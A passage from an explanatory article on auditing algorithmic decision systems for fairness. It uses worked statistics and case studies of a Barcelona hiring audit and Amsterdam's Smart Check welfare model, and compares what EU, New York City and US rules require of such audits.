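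| 12,500 | 3.9 to 6.1 points | 0.80 to 0.87 |

With 500 people per group, the data are compatible with equal treatment and also with a clear failure of the four-fifths rule. With 5,000, chance no longer plausibly explains the gap, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8. Placing the whole interval above 0.8 takes about 12,300 people per group. An auditor who reports only that the model passed, or only that the difference was not statistically significant, leaves out most of this information.

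The ratio is also a poor guide to how many people a gap affects. Selection rates of 3 and 2.5 per cent have the same ratio as rates of 30 and 25 per cent, but the first pair differs by half a percentage point and the second by five.

In Barcelona, the overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's, with a p-value below 0.001. That is strong evidence that the true rates differed, but it doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8, and Galdón-Clavell advises caution with estimates so close to that threshold. For non-binary candidates the ratio was far lower, at 0.295, but the audit had only 285 records for them.

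Testing smaller groups can reveal disparities that don't show up in the overall results, but it also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about one statistically significant gap by chance, even if no real gap exists. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the most important comparisons in advance and repeating any surprising result on new data.

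Error rates are harder to measure than selection rates because they require outcomes for people the model did not select. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 welfare applications, and investigators find errors in 60 of the 100. If nobody checks the other 900, the auditor can't tell how many errors the model missed. If investigators check a random 100 of those and find errors in five, the model probably missed about 45 in total, and so found 60 of 105, or 57 per cent. But five in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 1.6 and 11.3 per cent, so the model may have found anywhere from 37 to 80 per cent of the errors.

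A lender has the same problem with the applicants it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses.

After measuring a gap, an auditor can use attributions to divide it among the features and decide where to look for the cause. Group metrics do not provide this information. Barach points out that an employer who fails a hiring audit cannot tell from the impact ratios which decisions or factors produced the disparity.

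### Outcomes in use

A model is usually one step in a longer process, and small gaps between groups can accumulate across the steps. If women pass each of three stages at 90 per cent of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80 per cent. But women then get through all three stages at about 73 per cent of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below the threshold.

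Galdón-Clavell examined seven stages of an agency's process in Barcelona, from the employer's vacancy to the delivery of the shortlist. Staff chose the search terms and reviewed the results without recording their reasons. The agency also didn't systematically record what happened to candidates after it sent their names to employers, so the audit could not track whether they were hired.

Results also change over time. The gap in shortlisting between men and women in Barcelona shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would not have reliably described the other. Attributions can help monitor such changes if they divide the model's error among the features, as they did for the hospital's operating room model, but this too requires the true outcomes.

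A trial in which a model's scores have no consequences can reveal unequal error rates before the model affects anyone. Amsterdam ran such a trial before it used a model on welfare applicants. A trial cannot show the full effects on people's lives, however, and Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred.

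### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

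Smart Check was unusually easy to explain. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, so anyone can plot how each one changes the score. It had 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register describes the model as transparent about which data led to a flag.

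The label and the training data were weaker. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that deciding which applications had deserved investigation was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

In 2022 the city ran the first version on about a year of recent applications. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

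"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. This is because the recorded need for investigation differed between the groups. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53 per cent of Dutch and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

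The city did this by reweighting the training data. Cases that deserved an investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. The city did the opposite for cases that did not deserve one. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases are labeled worthy of investigation. Weighting the 60 by 0.83 and the 40 by 1.25 makes each set count as about 50, so the model no longer learns that one group is more suspicious.

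This correction removes an error if the original difference came from biased caseworkers, but adds one if the difference was real. The training data alone can't show which is true.

After the reweighting, the share of wrongly flagged applicants was almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children in how often the model flagged applicants who did not need investigating. The city had not examined this second gap.

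In spring and summer 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time, it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

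The difference between the training cases and real applicants probably explains some of the excess flags. For example, a model might flag 80 per cent of applications with problems and 20 per cent of those without. If 500 of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 500 in total, and 80 per cent of those flags are correct. If only 70 have problems, it flags 56 of them and 186 of the rest, so only 23 per cent of its flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports believes Amsterdam could have reduced the number of flags by raising its threshold of 0.56, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

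Chance may account for part of the reversal. Neither article gives a margin of error for the 22 per cent. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.98 to 1.52, a range that includes equal rates. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have settled the question. But the city could not show that the model was fair, and the model's performance gave little reason to take the risk.

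The model's curves, which had no entry for gender or nationality, showed none of these gaps. The pilot used the same reweighted model as the last test, so the curves were the same, but the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants went from almost nothing to a disadvantage for the Dutch. The city found the problem by comparing errors across groups on new applications.

Some critics objected to the project's purpose rather than its error rates. In 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Auditors cannot answer this objection with a fairness metric, so they examine a project's purpose first.

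An audit should also measure the process that a model would replace. Amsterdam did this and found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center quotes one of the model's developers, who was uneasy about the decision to stop because the city went back to those caseworkers.

### What the rules require

Existing rules tend to cover only part of such an audit. The table compares what five of them require from developers or users of a model:

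| Rule | Explanations | Metrics | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | No | No fixed fairness metric | Origin, labelling, coverage and possible biases |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | Selection rates and impact ratios | No review of training data |
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons for refusing credit | No | No |
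| US bank guidance of 2011 | Reasons for the model's design | Predictions compared with outcomes | Quality and relevance |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Developers must document where their data came from and what the data are supposed to measure. They must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must represent the people concerned well enough for the system's purpose.

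These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a city that introduced a model like Smart Check today could have several years before Article 10 applied to it.

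Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The amendment does not postpone it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the provisions not already in force or postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, which should include Article 86. That could be disputed, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

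An attribution could form part of such an explanation, but Article 86 does not prescribe a method. A 2016 French law comes closer to requiring attributions. It requires public bodies to tell people, on request, the parameters of an algorithmic decision and, where appropriate, the weight of each in their own case.

Regulation B has long required American lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, usually no more than four. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A typical reason is that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. Lenders can use attributions to find such reasons, but the top reason may change with the background data or when the model is retrained. Even a correct list of reasons doesn't show whether the lender refuses creditworthy people in one group more often than in another.

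Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent audit every year. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, but it need not explain any individual decision, examine the rest of the hiring process, or show that the tool picks people who do the job well.

Compliance appears to be poor. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study that found only 5 per cent of the employers covered had published an audit, and 96 per cent of the published audits reported passing ratios. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence about the tools in general. A passing ratio may also have a wide margin of error, as in the example with 500 people per group.

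The guidance for banks covers the most steps. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers. The guidance divides validation into three parts. The first is to evaluate the model's "conceptual soundness" by checking whether theory and evidence support its design, assumptions and choice of variables. The second is to keep monitoring the model, and the third is to compare its predictions with what happened.

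Attributions can support the first part by showing whether a model uses its variables as the theory predicts, but they cannot replace the third. The guidance is about the risk that a bad model poses to the bank, so it doesn't require error rates by race or sex. A bank that followed it closely would still need to test fairness separately.

### When auditors lack data or protected attributes

Outside auditors can carry out such an audit without seeing the data if the organisation that holds it runs the tests for them. Auditors often object that they have no access, since privacy law may forbid sharing records and a supplier may keep its model secret. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam gave its journalists the code and several versions of the model, but could not hand over applicants' records because of data protection law. The journalists wrote the tests,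 city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. These covered eight demographic divisions, such as Dutch citizenship and parenthood, for three datasets and for the model before and after the correction.

This arrangement requires trust, because the auditor can't check that the totals are genuine. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed slightly from those it had published. An independent body that holds the data and runs the tests would be more reliable than the organisation being audited.

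Secrecy about outcomes hinders an audit more than secrecy about the model. An auditor may need to run a company's model to check its explanations, but can compare error rates between groups using only the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group. In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the auditor knew how TalentClue matched candidates to vacancies, but the auditor could compare shortlisting rates. The auditor could not test the platform's search separately, because nobody had recorded which candidates it left out.

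Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law in the EU can also obtain documentation about a system through the authority that supervises the market. Journalists and researchers don't have this right.

Missing protected attributes are a harder problem. In the Barcelona records, 24 per cent of entries lacked gender, which is enough to hide a large disparity. Suppose there are 380 men, 380 women and 240 people of unknown gender, and the agency shortlists 10 per cent of each group. Among people of known gender, men and women are shortlisted at the same rate. But if the unknown group is half men and half women, and all 24 of its shortlisted members are men, the agency has shortlisted 62 of 500 men and 38 of 500 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.61. This is the worst case for women for an even split, and an auditor should report it along with the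 ratio for the known cases.

European law now makes it easier to collect the missing information. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The new permission for other developers and users does not oblige them to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out.

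Where the law restricts collecting data on group membership, as American credit rules do, an auditor can estimate each person's group from other information, such as surname and address. Errors in these estimates usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, the groups are equally large, and the estimate is right for 80 per cent of people in each. If the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the bank approves 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 per cent of the people the auditor places in A and 64 per cent of those placed in B. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows how accurate the estimates are can correct for this.

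An auditor can also look for groups with unusually bad results without using protected attributes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies such a tool to a government model. This can help the auditor decide where to investigate, but a group it finds may have nothing to do with ethnicity or sex, and someone still has to establish who its members are. Even a small survey in which people state their own ethnicity or sex would provide more direct evidence, as long as the auditor reports its margin of error.
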